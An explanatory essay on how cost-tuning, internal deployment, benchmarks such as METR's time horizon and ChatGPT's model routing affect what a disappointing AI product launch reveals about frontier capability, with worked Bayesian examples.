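# What cost-optimized consumer AI products reveal about frontier capability

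## From a trained model to a consumer product

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell the use of them, mostly through chat apps and through programming interfaces that other firms build on. Outsiders judge the state of the technology largely by these products. Before releasing a product, a developer makes many decisions that give up some of the model's capability for a lower price, faster answers or room for more users. The developer may also have a stronger model that it has not put on sale. So when a much-awaited product is barely better than its predecessor, it does not directly follow that AI itself has stalled, although some people conclude this. How much a weak launch should lower estimates of the strongest existing AI depends on the developer's decisions and on which of at least four meanings of "the best AI" people have in mind.

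### From training to release

The work starts with pretraining. The developer feeds a neural network an enormous body of text and code and adjusts it, step by step, until it predicts the next token well (a token is a word or a piece of one). This yields a base model, which can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Developers can compare base models by log-perplexity, the average error in predicting text the model has never seen. For each of the $N$ tokens in that text, one takes the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the token that really came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

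$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Lower scores are better. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, for instance, scores 0.819 on a dataset that OpenAI uses for this purpose, roughly the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz relayed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, 0.819 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 44% (as a geometric mean).

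At this stage, developers cut costs mainly by choosing a smaller model. A larger network usually predicts better, but it needs more computation for each token it writes, and the developer pays for that computation in every answer to every user. GPT-4.5 was larger than OpenAI's other models of its period, and its log-perplexity is close to that of the later GPT-5.5. A company with a very large audience still has good reason to offer a smaller model in its standard app instead.

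Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes this limit, drawing on MIT Technology Review.

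Post-training can produce very large gains that need not show up in the base model. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5. As thezvi points out, the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Yet over those years the length of software task that OpenAI's best models could complete, measured by how long it takes a human programmer, rose from about four minutes to roughly six hours, according to estimates from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cited in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Part of the contrast may be an artefact, since OpenAI's test sample is small and the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Pretraining progress has also sped up since. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*,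 Cotra and Denain (2026) find that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

In post-training, a developer can make a model faster but less thorough by teaching it to reason more briefly. The developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) and sell the small model. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One of them, a doctoral student, expected companies to distil their best base models into cheaper models for customers and keep the originals back, because selling the originals would be uneconomical and would let rivals copy them.

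Staff usually get a model before customers do. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic ran a 24-hour window of alignment tests on Claude Mythos Preview, then let its employees use the model widely during the later stages of its development. Research and customers compete for computation, because a chip that is answering customers cannot run experiments at the same time. This trade-off came up in ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues, and one researcher guessed that $100,000 of computation might do work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. Just as many interviews brought up the need to earn revenue and satisfy investors, which favors serving customers. These are opinions from 2025 about future models, but figures on a laboratory's own use are now available. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*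 (2026) reports that the median researcher's use of coding agents reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, and $23,000 at the 90th percentile, which no mass-market subscription could pay for.

Testing overlaps with internal use and can take days or months. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, so the model was already about half a year old at launch. Outside testers sometimes get access that customers don't. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails) and access to the model's raw reasoning. As a condition of this access, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. A developer can choose how long this stage lasts, and a longer stage means an older model at launch. The developer also decides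 how many refusals and filters to add, which make the product safer to sell to the general public but prevent customers from using some of its abilities.

The model then reaches the public in two forms. In an app such as ChatGPT, the developer makes most of the choices, including which model each plan includes, how many messages it allows, and how much reasoning effort a question gets, which is the computation the model may use to work out an answer before giving it. Some apps use a router to make some of these choices for each request. Because the user pays a flat fee or nothing, every long answer reduces the developer's margin. An application programming interface, or API, lets other companies' software call the model directly. The customer chooses the model, can often set the effort, and pays by the token, so the developer has less reason to economise. Many API customers still want a cheap,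 fast model, and OpenAI sells them "mini" and "nano" variants that it describes as smaller and faster than its flagship models.

### Four meanings of "the best AI"

A claim about what "the best AI" can do may refer to any of four things. OpenAI's position in late November 2026 shows how they can differ.

| Meaning | Who can use it | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest unreleased model | Staff and chosen testers | An internal model beyond GPT-6.2 |
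| The strongest public model at its highest setting (the public frontier) | Anyone who pays and knows which settings to choose | GPT-6.2 Astra at the highest reasoning effort on offer |
| The same model at ordinary settings | Anyone who pays for it | GPT-6.2 Astra at a lower effort |
| The default product | Everyone who opens the app | Whatever ChatGPT serves to a user who changes nothing |

The top row should be read with caution. OpenAI's chart shows a lower log-perplexity for the internal model than for GPT-6.2, but that measures only pretraining, and a base model may be of little practical use before post-training. Another company may also have a stronger model. The capability frontier, in the sense that matters for the state of AI, is what the strongest existing model from any developer, released or not, can do when used by people who know how to get the most out of it. If no developer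 is holding back a model stronger than the best public one, the capability frontier and the public frontier are the same.

The two middle rows involve the same trained weights but can still differ substantially. Charnock and colleagues note that computation at the time of answering can raise a model's effective capabilities far above what its training alone would suggest, and argue that companies should disclose how they allocate it. As for the bottom row, a company doesn't have to make its strongest model the default. OpenAI's November release included two models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, thezvi reports in *AI #196*. A person who never opens the settings hasn't chosen between them. Someone who tries the default product and concludes that the best AI still fails at some task is making a claim about the top row after testing only the bottom one.

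### Unreleased and internally deployed models

Writers on AI companies often don't distinguish unreleased models from models that the companies use in-house. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". On that definition, a model stops being internally deployed when it is released to the public, even if the developer's engineers keep using it to build its successor.

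Charnock and colleagues reject this. They define an internally deployed model as one that carries out "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure. Examples are AI research itself, generating training data and evaluating other models. Most questions of oversight, such as how much autonomy the model has and what controls prevent an accident, don't depend on whether outsiders can use it too. Charnock and colleagues use a separate term, "unreleased model", for a model that only the developer, or almost only the developer, can use.

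A model can be unreleased, do privileged work, or both. Claude Mythos Preview met both descriptions while Anthropic's staff worked with it before release. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a public product that OpenAI's research team has also used to monitor and debug a training run. A model that has finished training but sits idle on a server is unreleased and does no privileged work.

A laboratory's staff may be using the same model the company sells, only with far more computation, so heavy internal use of AI is not in itself evidence of a stronger hidden model. More specific evidence of hidden models now exists for Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and identified three recent unreleased models, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026.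 All three are better than any model the public has seen, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors).

### Two common yardsticks

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or fixed sets of test problems, into a single score. According to Epoch, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Both figures appear in a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

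A single score hides differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeed on their own in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The trend also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with steady progress and one jump, and that the acceleration is clear only when the internal models are counted too.

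*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times human experts on most of its tasks and estimates the rest, runs the model six times on each, fits a curve of the model's success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work unattended, and AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. It is also not a sharp cutoff between tasks a model can and can't do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest, according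 to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The time horizon leaves out most ordinary work. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. None involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. *Against the METR graph* emphasizes both points, which Witkin takes from METR's own list of caveats. He concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That is too strong if the aim is to compare models on the same tasks, but it is a fair warning against equating a six-hour horizon with six hours of a professional's job.

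Evidence from inside the laboratories supports the warning. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas METR had already estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's own tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such gaps prove benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work. The gaps do show that a time horizon measured on tidy tasks will not carry over to messy ones. The OpenAI figures are also an imperfect measure of growth in capability, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as the models improve.

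The measure is also imprecise at the top of its range. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. METR (2026) acknowledged this as a sign that the results grow more sensitive to analysis choices as models solve more of the hard tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from that November, added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

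METR publishes these horizons only for public models. Its testers choose suitable tools for each model and check that it had enough tokens, so a published horizon is closer to what the best public models can do than to anything a casual user sees in an app.

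## How far a disappointing launch should move a belief

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a disappointing launch reflects slower progress at the frontier, the company's trade-offs, or both. How far the launch should change their view depends on how often such launches happen when progress has slowed, compared with when it hasn't.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the capability frontier is still advancing at about its recent pace, and $\bar H$ the hypothesis that it has stalled. The odds on $H$ are its probability divided by the probability of $\bar H$, so someone who believes $H$ at 70% gives it odds of 7 to 3. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence $E$ multiplies those odds:

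$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\bar H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \bar H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\bar H)}$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986) illustrates it with a murder trial. A fingerprint laboratory rates the match with the prints on the weapon at 0.80 for the first suspect, 0.60 for the second and 0.50 for the third. The first suspect has the best match, but the others are close, so the report raises the probability that he was the last to hold the weapon only from 60% to 68%. Similarly, a launch that looks exactly like a stall is weak evidence of one if launches often look that way when there is no stall.

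The numbers in the following example are invented. Someone thinks it 70% likely that the frontier is on trend and 30% likely that it has stalled. They also think it 80% likely that a new product is cost-tuned, meaning that the developer gave up a good deal of capability for price, speed or capacity, and 20% likely that the developer built it as a flagship to show the best it can do. They hold to the 80% whatever the frontier is doing, although a stall might itself push a company towards cutting costs. Their chances of a disappointing launch are these:

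| | Frontier on trend | Frontier stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-tuned product | 60% | 80% |
| Flagship | 15% | 85% |

With a stalled frontier, a flagship disappoints slightly more often than a cheap product because people expect more of it.

If the frontier is on trend, the overall chance of disappointment is $0.8\times0.60+0.2\times0.15=0.51$. If it has stalled, the chance is $0.8\times0.80+0.2\times0.85=0.81$. The likelihood ratio is $0.51/0.81$, or about 0.63. Multiplying the prior odds of 7 to 3 by this ratio gives about 1.47 to 1, so the disappointing launch lowers the probability that the frontier is on trend from 70% to just under 60%.

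The disappointing launch would have lowered the person's belief far more if they had known that the product was a flagship. The likelihood ratio would then be $0.15/0.85$, and the belief would drop from 70% to 29%. If they had known it was cost-tuned, the ratio would be $0.60/0.80$, and the belief would drop only to 64%.

How far the belief falls depends on the estimated chance that the product was cost-tuned. If that chance is 50% instead of 80%, the launch lowers the belief to 51%, and if it is 95%, to 63%. The result also depends heavily on how often cost-tuned products disappoint when nothing is wrong at the frontier. If they do so 40% of the time instead of 60%, even a product that everyone knows to be cost-tuned lowers the belief to 54%. Two people can therefore agree about the state of AI before a launch and disagree after it because they have different views of how often cost-tuned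 products normally disappoint.

Nobody has measured the 80% either. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question in interviews by Field and colleagues, half expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. They were talking about future models, and withholding a model is different from cutting the cost of one already on sale. Still, their answers make it reasonable to start by assuming that a public product may not be the best its developer has.

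### How cost-tuning explains away a weak product

Learning that a product was cost-tuned restores some of the lost belief in progress, even though cost-tuning and progress are independent in this example. Pearl describes the same pattern with a burglar alarm. A neighbor phones Mr. Holmes at work to say his alarm is sounding. As he drives home fearing a burglary, he hears a radio report of an earthquake, which he knows can set off the alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, but the news makes a burglary less likely because it "explains away" the alarm. If Holmes had heard about the earthquake before the phone call, he would have had no reason to change his estimate of the chance of a burglary.

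Here the stall corresponds to the burglary and cost-tuning to the earthquake. Before the launch, news that the company is cutting costs doesn't change the chance of a stall, which stays at 30%. The disappointing launch raises that chance to about 40%, and raises the chance that the product was cost-tuned from 80% to 88%. If the company then confirms that it built the product to be cheap, the chance of a stall falls to 36%. It stays above 30% because cost-tuned products disappoint more often when the frontier has stalled.

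This is why a fixed rule such as "a weak launch means slower progress" works badly. Pearl and Russell's *Bayesian Networks* notes that rule-based systems in general have particular trouble with explaining away. The rule would need to give a different answer whenever new details emerged about how the company built the product.

Two causes of the same event don't always compete, however. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, note that confirming one cause can also increase belief in another. For a disappointing launch $D$, confirmation of cost-tuning makes a stall less likely only if

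$$\frac{P(D\mid \text{stalled, cost-tuned})}{P(D\mid \text{on trend, cost-tuned})}<\frac{P(D\mid \text{stalled, flagship})}{P(D\mid \text{on trend, flagship})}$$

In the example, the left side is 1.3 and the right side is 5.7. But suppose that a year of normal progress is enough to make even a cheap new model clearly better than its predecessor, and that a developer can make up for a stalled frontier in its flagship product by spending more on each answer. The chance of disappointment is then 10% with cost-tuning alone or a stall alone, 80% with both, and 5% with neither. The left side is now 8 and the right side 2, so hearing that a disappointing product was cost-tuned should make people *more* worried about a stall. Anyone who offers cost-tuning as an excuse is assuming that it would have spoiled the launch even with normal progress, which is often plausible but needs an argument.

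### Good launches have to count as well

Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took either a bad life or a good one as proof of a woman's guilt, since they believed witches try to seem virtuous. Someone who treats every strong launch as proof of rapid progress, and every weak one as proof that the company is hiding something better, is making the same mistake. So is a sceptic who attributes weak launches to stalled progress and strong ones to cheating at benchmarks.

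The mathematical reason is short. Either the evidence $E$ turns up or it doesn't, so

$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid \bar E)\,P(\bar E)$$

The present belief must equal the average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each outcome is. This is a case of what probability theorists call the law of total expectation, which LessWrong's reference entry on the principle, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, lists as an alternative name.

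In the worked example, the probability of a disappointing launch is $0.7\times0.51+0.3\times0.81=0.60$. A disappointment lowers the belief to about 60%, while a launch that doesn't disappoint raises it to about 86%. The probability-weighted average of these two beliefs is $0.60\times0.595+0.40\times0.8575=0.70$, the same as the belief before the launch. Because this person expects disappointment more often than not, a disappointment moves them less than a success would.

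Yudkowsky points out that, by the same constraint, any excuse that weakens the evidence from a bad outcome must also weaken the evidence from a good one. The table gives the probability that the frontier is on trend, given each outcome and what the observer knows about the product.

| The observer knows that the product is | After a disappointment | After no disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind (no information) | 60% | 86% |
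| Cost-tuned | 64% | 82% |
| A flagship | 29% | 93% |

An observer who decides before the launch that the product will be too cheap to reveal much can dismiss a disappointment, but must also give a success less weight than they would for a flagship. An observer who decides after the reviews are in can easily choose whichever row gives the answer they prefer.

### A floor but no ceiling

Disappointment with a product depends partly on what people expected, so it is different evidence from the product's actual abilities. The product's successes are much stronger evidence about the frontier than its failures. If it can do something, the best existing AI can do it too, since the product is itself an existing AI. A task the product fails at may still be possible for a stronger model, or for the same model with better tools.

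Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe how changing the software around a model raised its test score. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the vulnerabilities of one type in CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws. A project called Naptime then gave the model new scaffolding, the software that supplies its tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of those vulnerabilities on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have got the most out of it.

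A product's failure is still some evidence that the frontier can't do the task either. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that the best existing AI can do a certain task, and thinks the product can do 40% of the tasks that the best AI can (these numbers are also invented). If the product succeeds, the chance rises to 100%. The chances after success and failure, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average 50%, so a failure has to lower the chance, in this case to $0.5\times0.6/(0.5\times0.6+0.5)=37.5\%$. If the product could do 95% of those tasks, a failure would lower the chance to about 5%.

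Barnett and Thiergart are right that failure never proves a limit on capability. They also argue that failure by itself isn't strong evidence of one. This is true when testers have made little effort or the product is far from the frontier, but much less so when skilled testers have spent weeks on a flagship.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reasoned the same way about GPT-5. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that the company would not release a model with that capability for many months. The commenter inferred that GPT-5 might be well behind OpenAI's internal models, but still thought that an unexpectedly good or bad GPT-5 would be informative.

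Frontier capability is at least as high as the best that any company's products have shown. If one company's launch disappoints while a rival already sells a model at the expected level, the launch may be bad news about that company, but it can't lower that minimum. A disappointing launch matters most for the industry as a whole when it comes from the company widely expected to advance the frontier.

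A high benchmark score sets a floor only for performance on that benchmark and very similar tasks. Like time horizons, benchmark scores may not carry over to messier work, and some habits that raise them do harm outside the test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that a model can gain accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions by always guessing, a habit that would make it worse at helping doctors make decisions.

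Scores can also be too low for reasons unrelated to ability. A refusal, a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) or a crashed server can stop an agent halfway. *Open-World Evaluations* suggests having people clear such obstacles, which is practical for a few tasks but not for hundreds. Measuring average performance requires large samples, but a few well-supported attempts can be enough to show what a model can do at its best. However, one success in a hundred tries shows only that the model can do the task, not that anyone could rely on it to do so.

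### Measuring the surprise in points

Most launches come with scores, so it helps to replace "disappointing" with a number of points on an index such as the ECI. Write the product's score as the frontier's score minus a gap:

$$Y=F-G$$

Before the launch, an observer expects the frontier to be at $\mu_F$ with standard deviation $\sigma_F$, and the gap to be $\mu_G$ with standard deviation $\sigma_G$. (A standard deviation is a measure of how uncertain they are.) If the frontier and the gap are independent and both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of the frontier after seeing a product score $y$ is

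$$E[F\mid Y=y]=\mu_F+\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_G^2}\,\bigl[y-(\mu_F-\mu_G)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between the actual score and the one the observer expected. The fraction is the share of the surprise to attribute to the frontier. It is the covariance of $F$ and $Y$, which is $\sigma_F^2$, divided by the variance of $Y$, which is $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_G^2$.

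Suppose an observer's estimate of the frontier has a standard deviation of 3 points, and their estimate of the gap has a standard deviation of 4. The fraction of a shortfall to subtract from the frontier estimate is $9/(9+16)=0.36$. If the product falls 5 points short of expectations, the frontier estimate should fall by 1.8 points and the gap estimate should rise by the other 3.2. If the standard deviation for the gap were 1 point instead, the fraction would be $9/(9+1)=0.9$, and the same shortfall would lower the frontier estimate by 4.5 points.

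How little a disappointing launch should move an estimate of frontier capability depends on how uncertain the gap between products and the frontier is, not on how large it is. If outsiders knew that a company's frontier was always 20 points ahead of its products, they could infer the frontier almost exactly from each product. In practice, they know the gap much less precisely. Charnock and colleagues remark that the abilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially difficult to assess, which is a reason to assume a large $\sigma_G$.

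Engineers use the same calculation to recover a signal from a noisy measurement. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, the unknown quantity and the noise both have a variance of 1, so half of any surprise is attributed to each. In lecture slides from Stanford, the estimate is a weighted average of the prior expectation and the measurement, and it stays near the prior when the signal is weak compared with the noise. According to *The Geometry of Signal Extraction*, the fraction of a surprise attributed to the signal is also the share of the variation in the measurement that the signal accounts for. In the first example above, the frontier accounts for only 36% of the variation in product scores.

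Explaining away also happens here. If an insider later revealed that the gap was 5 points wider than expected, the estimate of the frontier would return to exactly where it was before the launch. The yes-or-no example leaves some suspicion of a stall because the observer learns only that the product is cost-tuned, not how much the tuning reduced its performance.

The formula assumes that the observer knows the right averages and standard deviations, which *The Geometry of Signal Extraction* calls "pretty unlikely". It also treats good and bad surprises alike, so it can put the frontier below the product. Suppose the observer expects the frontier at 170 and the product at 164, and the product scores 174. The formula puts the frontier at $170+0.36\times10=173.6$, which is below a model that anyone can buy. This happens because the formula uses a normal distribution, which allows the gap between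 the frontier and the product to be negative. The problem hardly matters for modest shortfalls, but after a large positive surprise the estimate has to be raised to at least the product's score.

### Level and rate

A gap distorts estimates of *where* the frontier is much more than estimates of *how fast it is moving*. Comparing two successive products gives

$$Y_2-Y_1=(F_2-F_1)-(G_2-G_1)$$

If the products trail the frontier by 5 points both times, they rise by as much as the frontier does. If the gap grows from 5 points to 9 while the frontier rises by 10, the products rise by only 6, and progress appears to have slowed by 40%. A gap that widens once and then stays constant distorts only one comparison, so it would have to keep widening to hide steady progress for years.

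Comparing successive launches is more informative than looking at any one launch, provided that the gap between the released product and frontier capability is fairly stable. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 4 points. If gaps varied independently from one launch to the next, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so the comparison would be noisier than a single launch. With a correlation of 0.9 between successive gaps, that figure drops to 1.8, and with a correlation of 0.5 the comparison is as noisy as a single launch. It also helps to compare a default product with the previous default product and a flagship with the previous flagship.

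When the gap between products and the frontier is a constant six-month delay, products improve as fast as the frontier, but a stall that begins today won't be visible in them for another six months. A lengthening delay makes progress look slower than it is. If the delay grows from four months to six over a year, products gain only ten months' worth of progress in that year. At the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured, they would rise by about 11.7.

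Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) applies this reasoning about rates. According to the post, METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with roughly 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. A constant gap between public and internal models would not affect these doubling times. The author still became less confident of very rapid progress, because he had thought it quite possible that the horizon would reach eight hours by that August, and GPT-5's was a little over two.

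The post also suggests that the faster doubling might have been a one-time jump when OpenAI released its o3 model, with progress since then back near its historical rate. It takes several more launches to tell whether a single jump is an acceleration or a single widening of the gap is a stall.

### Several disappointments in a row

Several disappointing launches can shift a belief substantially, even if each is weak evidence. Suppose observers know that five successive products are cost-tuned, so each has a 60% chance of disappointing even if the frontier is on trend, compared with 80% if it has stalled. Each disappointment then favours a stall by 4 to 3. An observer who starts out 70% confident that the frontier is on trend should drop to 64% after the first disappointment, then to 57%, 50%, 42% and about 36%. After all five, a stall is the more likely explanation.

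To be fair, the successes have to count too. With the same numbers, a cost-tuned product that doesn't disappoint favours steady progress by 2 to 1 (40% against 20%). Three disappointments and two successes would therefore raise the belief from 70% to about 80%. A commentator who counted only the disappointments would lower it instead.

Multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if the launches are independent given whether the frontier is on trend or stalled. Pearl states this condition for using each updated belief as the starting point for the next piece of evidence. Launches close together often violate it, because several companies may be short of the same chips, or one company may have decided to keep a whole series of models cheap.

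For example, suppose there is an even chance that chips are scarce throughout the period. Scarcity raises each product's chance of disappointing from 30% to 90% if the frontier is on trend, and from 65% to 95% if it has stalled. The average chances are still 60% and 80%, so the first disappointment again lowers the belief to 64%. But five in a row lower it only to 61%, instead of 36%, because by then they are mainly evidence that chips are scarce.

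Reviews of a single product are an even clearer case, since a hundred unhappy reviewers are all judging the same launch. Pearl also warns against passing a conclusion back to the evidence that produced it, because this counts the evidence twice. Someone can easily do this with a weak launch by deciding from it that progress has stalled, inferring that the company had nothing better to sell, and then treating the product as a failed flagship. In the worked example, this would lower the belief from 60% towards 29% without any new evidence.

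A reader of the Redwood Research post worried that its author was reading too much into GPT-5. OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could, to put pressure on Anthropic's prices, or to avoid alarming the public. The author replied that most of the change in their view came from the year as a whole, and that GPT-5 had only prompted them to write about it. That answers the objection about relying on one launch, but a common cause behind the whole year's releases would still weaken the evidence.

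The change was moderate. The author's probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to about 15%, and for the start of 2033 it fell from 50% to 45%. The first change implies that the evidence from those months was 1.9 times as likely if full automation does not arrive by 2029 as if it does. For 2033 the factor is only 1.2. The author had seen less progress than the fastest scenarios required, but enough to be more confident that a fairly fast trend would continue.

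## Routing and default settings

A chat app with a router varies in ability because different models answer different questions. When someone asked GPT-5 a question in August 2025, ChatGPT sent it to one of several models, and at first the app didn't make clear which. A bad answer could therefore have come from OpenAI's best public model or from a cheaper one.

### How a router chooses

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, gpt-5-main, which answers most questions, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, for harder ones. A router chooses between them based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on records of when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often the answers are correct. Once a user reaches a usage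 limit, smaller "mini" versions of both models take over.

OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture or training data, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes, so outsiders don't know how much weight the router gives each signal. This matters because people don't always prefer the more accurate answer. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of a later model because users preferred faster responses, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. A router that learns from the same preferences may send some questions to the fast model even when the slow one would answer them better.

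Academic researchers publish more about their methods. Typically, they send the same sample of prompts to every candidate model and record which models succeed. The router learns to predict those results from the prompt, and then has to weigh quality against cost. *R2-Router* (2026) defines the ideal choice as the one with the highest value of $(1-\lambda)Q-\lambda C$, where $Q$ is the quality of the answer, $C$ is its cost, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the operator's concern for cost. Under this rule, a reasoning model $R$ should replace a fast model $F$ only if

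$$(1-\lambda)(Q_R-Q_F)>\lambda(C_R-C_F)$$

In an invented example, the reasoning model has an 85% chance of answering a question correctly and the fast model 70%, and their costs, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.25 and 0.05. With $\lambda=0.3$, the left side is 0.105 and the right side is 0.06, so the question goes to the reasoning model. With $\lambda=0.5$, the sides are 0.075 and 0.10, so it goes to the fast model. The user is now less likely to get a correct answer, although neither model has changed. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that operators also have to reset the cutoff whenever the price gap between the models changes.

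How much quality routing loses depends on the task. *Smart Model Routing* gives results for a router that divided questions between GPT-4 and a weaker model. At one setting, it cut costs by a factor of about 3.7 on MT Bench, a conversation test, and kept roughly 95% of GPT-4's score. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it cut costs by a factor of only 1.5 and kept 87%. Someone who judged the system by chatting with it would have noticed less loss of quality than someone who gave it math problems.

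### Routing doesn't have to weaken a product

In principle, a product with a router can outperform every model inside it, because models fail on different questions. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a router that always picked the best model for the question would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model. Imperfect routers sometimes outperform a single large model too. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), a router averaged 73.6% on a group of tests, against 70.9% for the largest model alone. "Bandit feedback" means the router learns only from the result of the model it picked, as a router in a live product usually must.

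However, routers still miss most of the possible gain. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods across 33 models and 21 datasets, and *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores. Choosing a model at random scored 48.8, the best single model 68.0, the best router 71.9 and a perfect router 91.6. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shortfall to routers learning mainly how strong each model is on average, and much less about which one will succeed on a particular question. A training set of 300,000 queries, larger networks and more thorough training together improved eight routers by an average of only 1.24 percentage points.

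Commercial routers can do worse than random choice. According to *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), OpenRouter's automatic router scored 76.1% at its medium setting, 3.9 points below a router that chose randomly between OpenAI's Luna and Sol models (presumably at the same cost). Azure's router, set to favor quality, scored 1.3 points below random choice, which is within the margin of error. OpenAI can train ChatGPT's router on far more data than academic researchers have, but Lu and colleagues' findings suggest that more data alone would not help much. It would be unsafe to assume that ChatGPT's router reliably sent hard questions to the reasoning model.

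### The failure at launch

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 became the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users, and a single automatic system replaced a long menu of models. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that Altman wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had broken on 7 August "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. He also promised to adjust which questions go to the fast model and which go to the reasoning model.

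Users who had deliberately chosen a strong model had the most to lose from routing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the earlier reasoning model o3 answered 54% correctly without web access, gpt-5-thinking 55%, gpt-5-main 46% and GPT-4o, the previous default, 44%. At least on this test, a subscriber who used to pick o3 and now got gpt-5-main had a less accurate model, while someone who had always used the default got a slightly better one. Experienced users are also more likely to publish their opinion of a launch.

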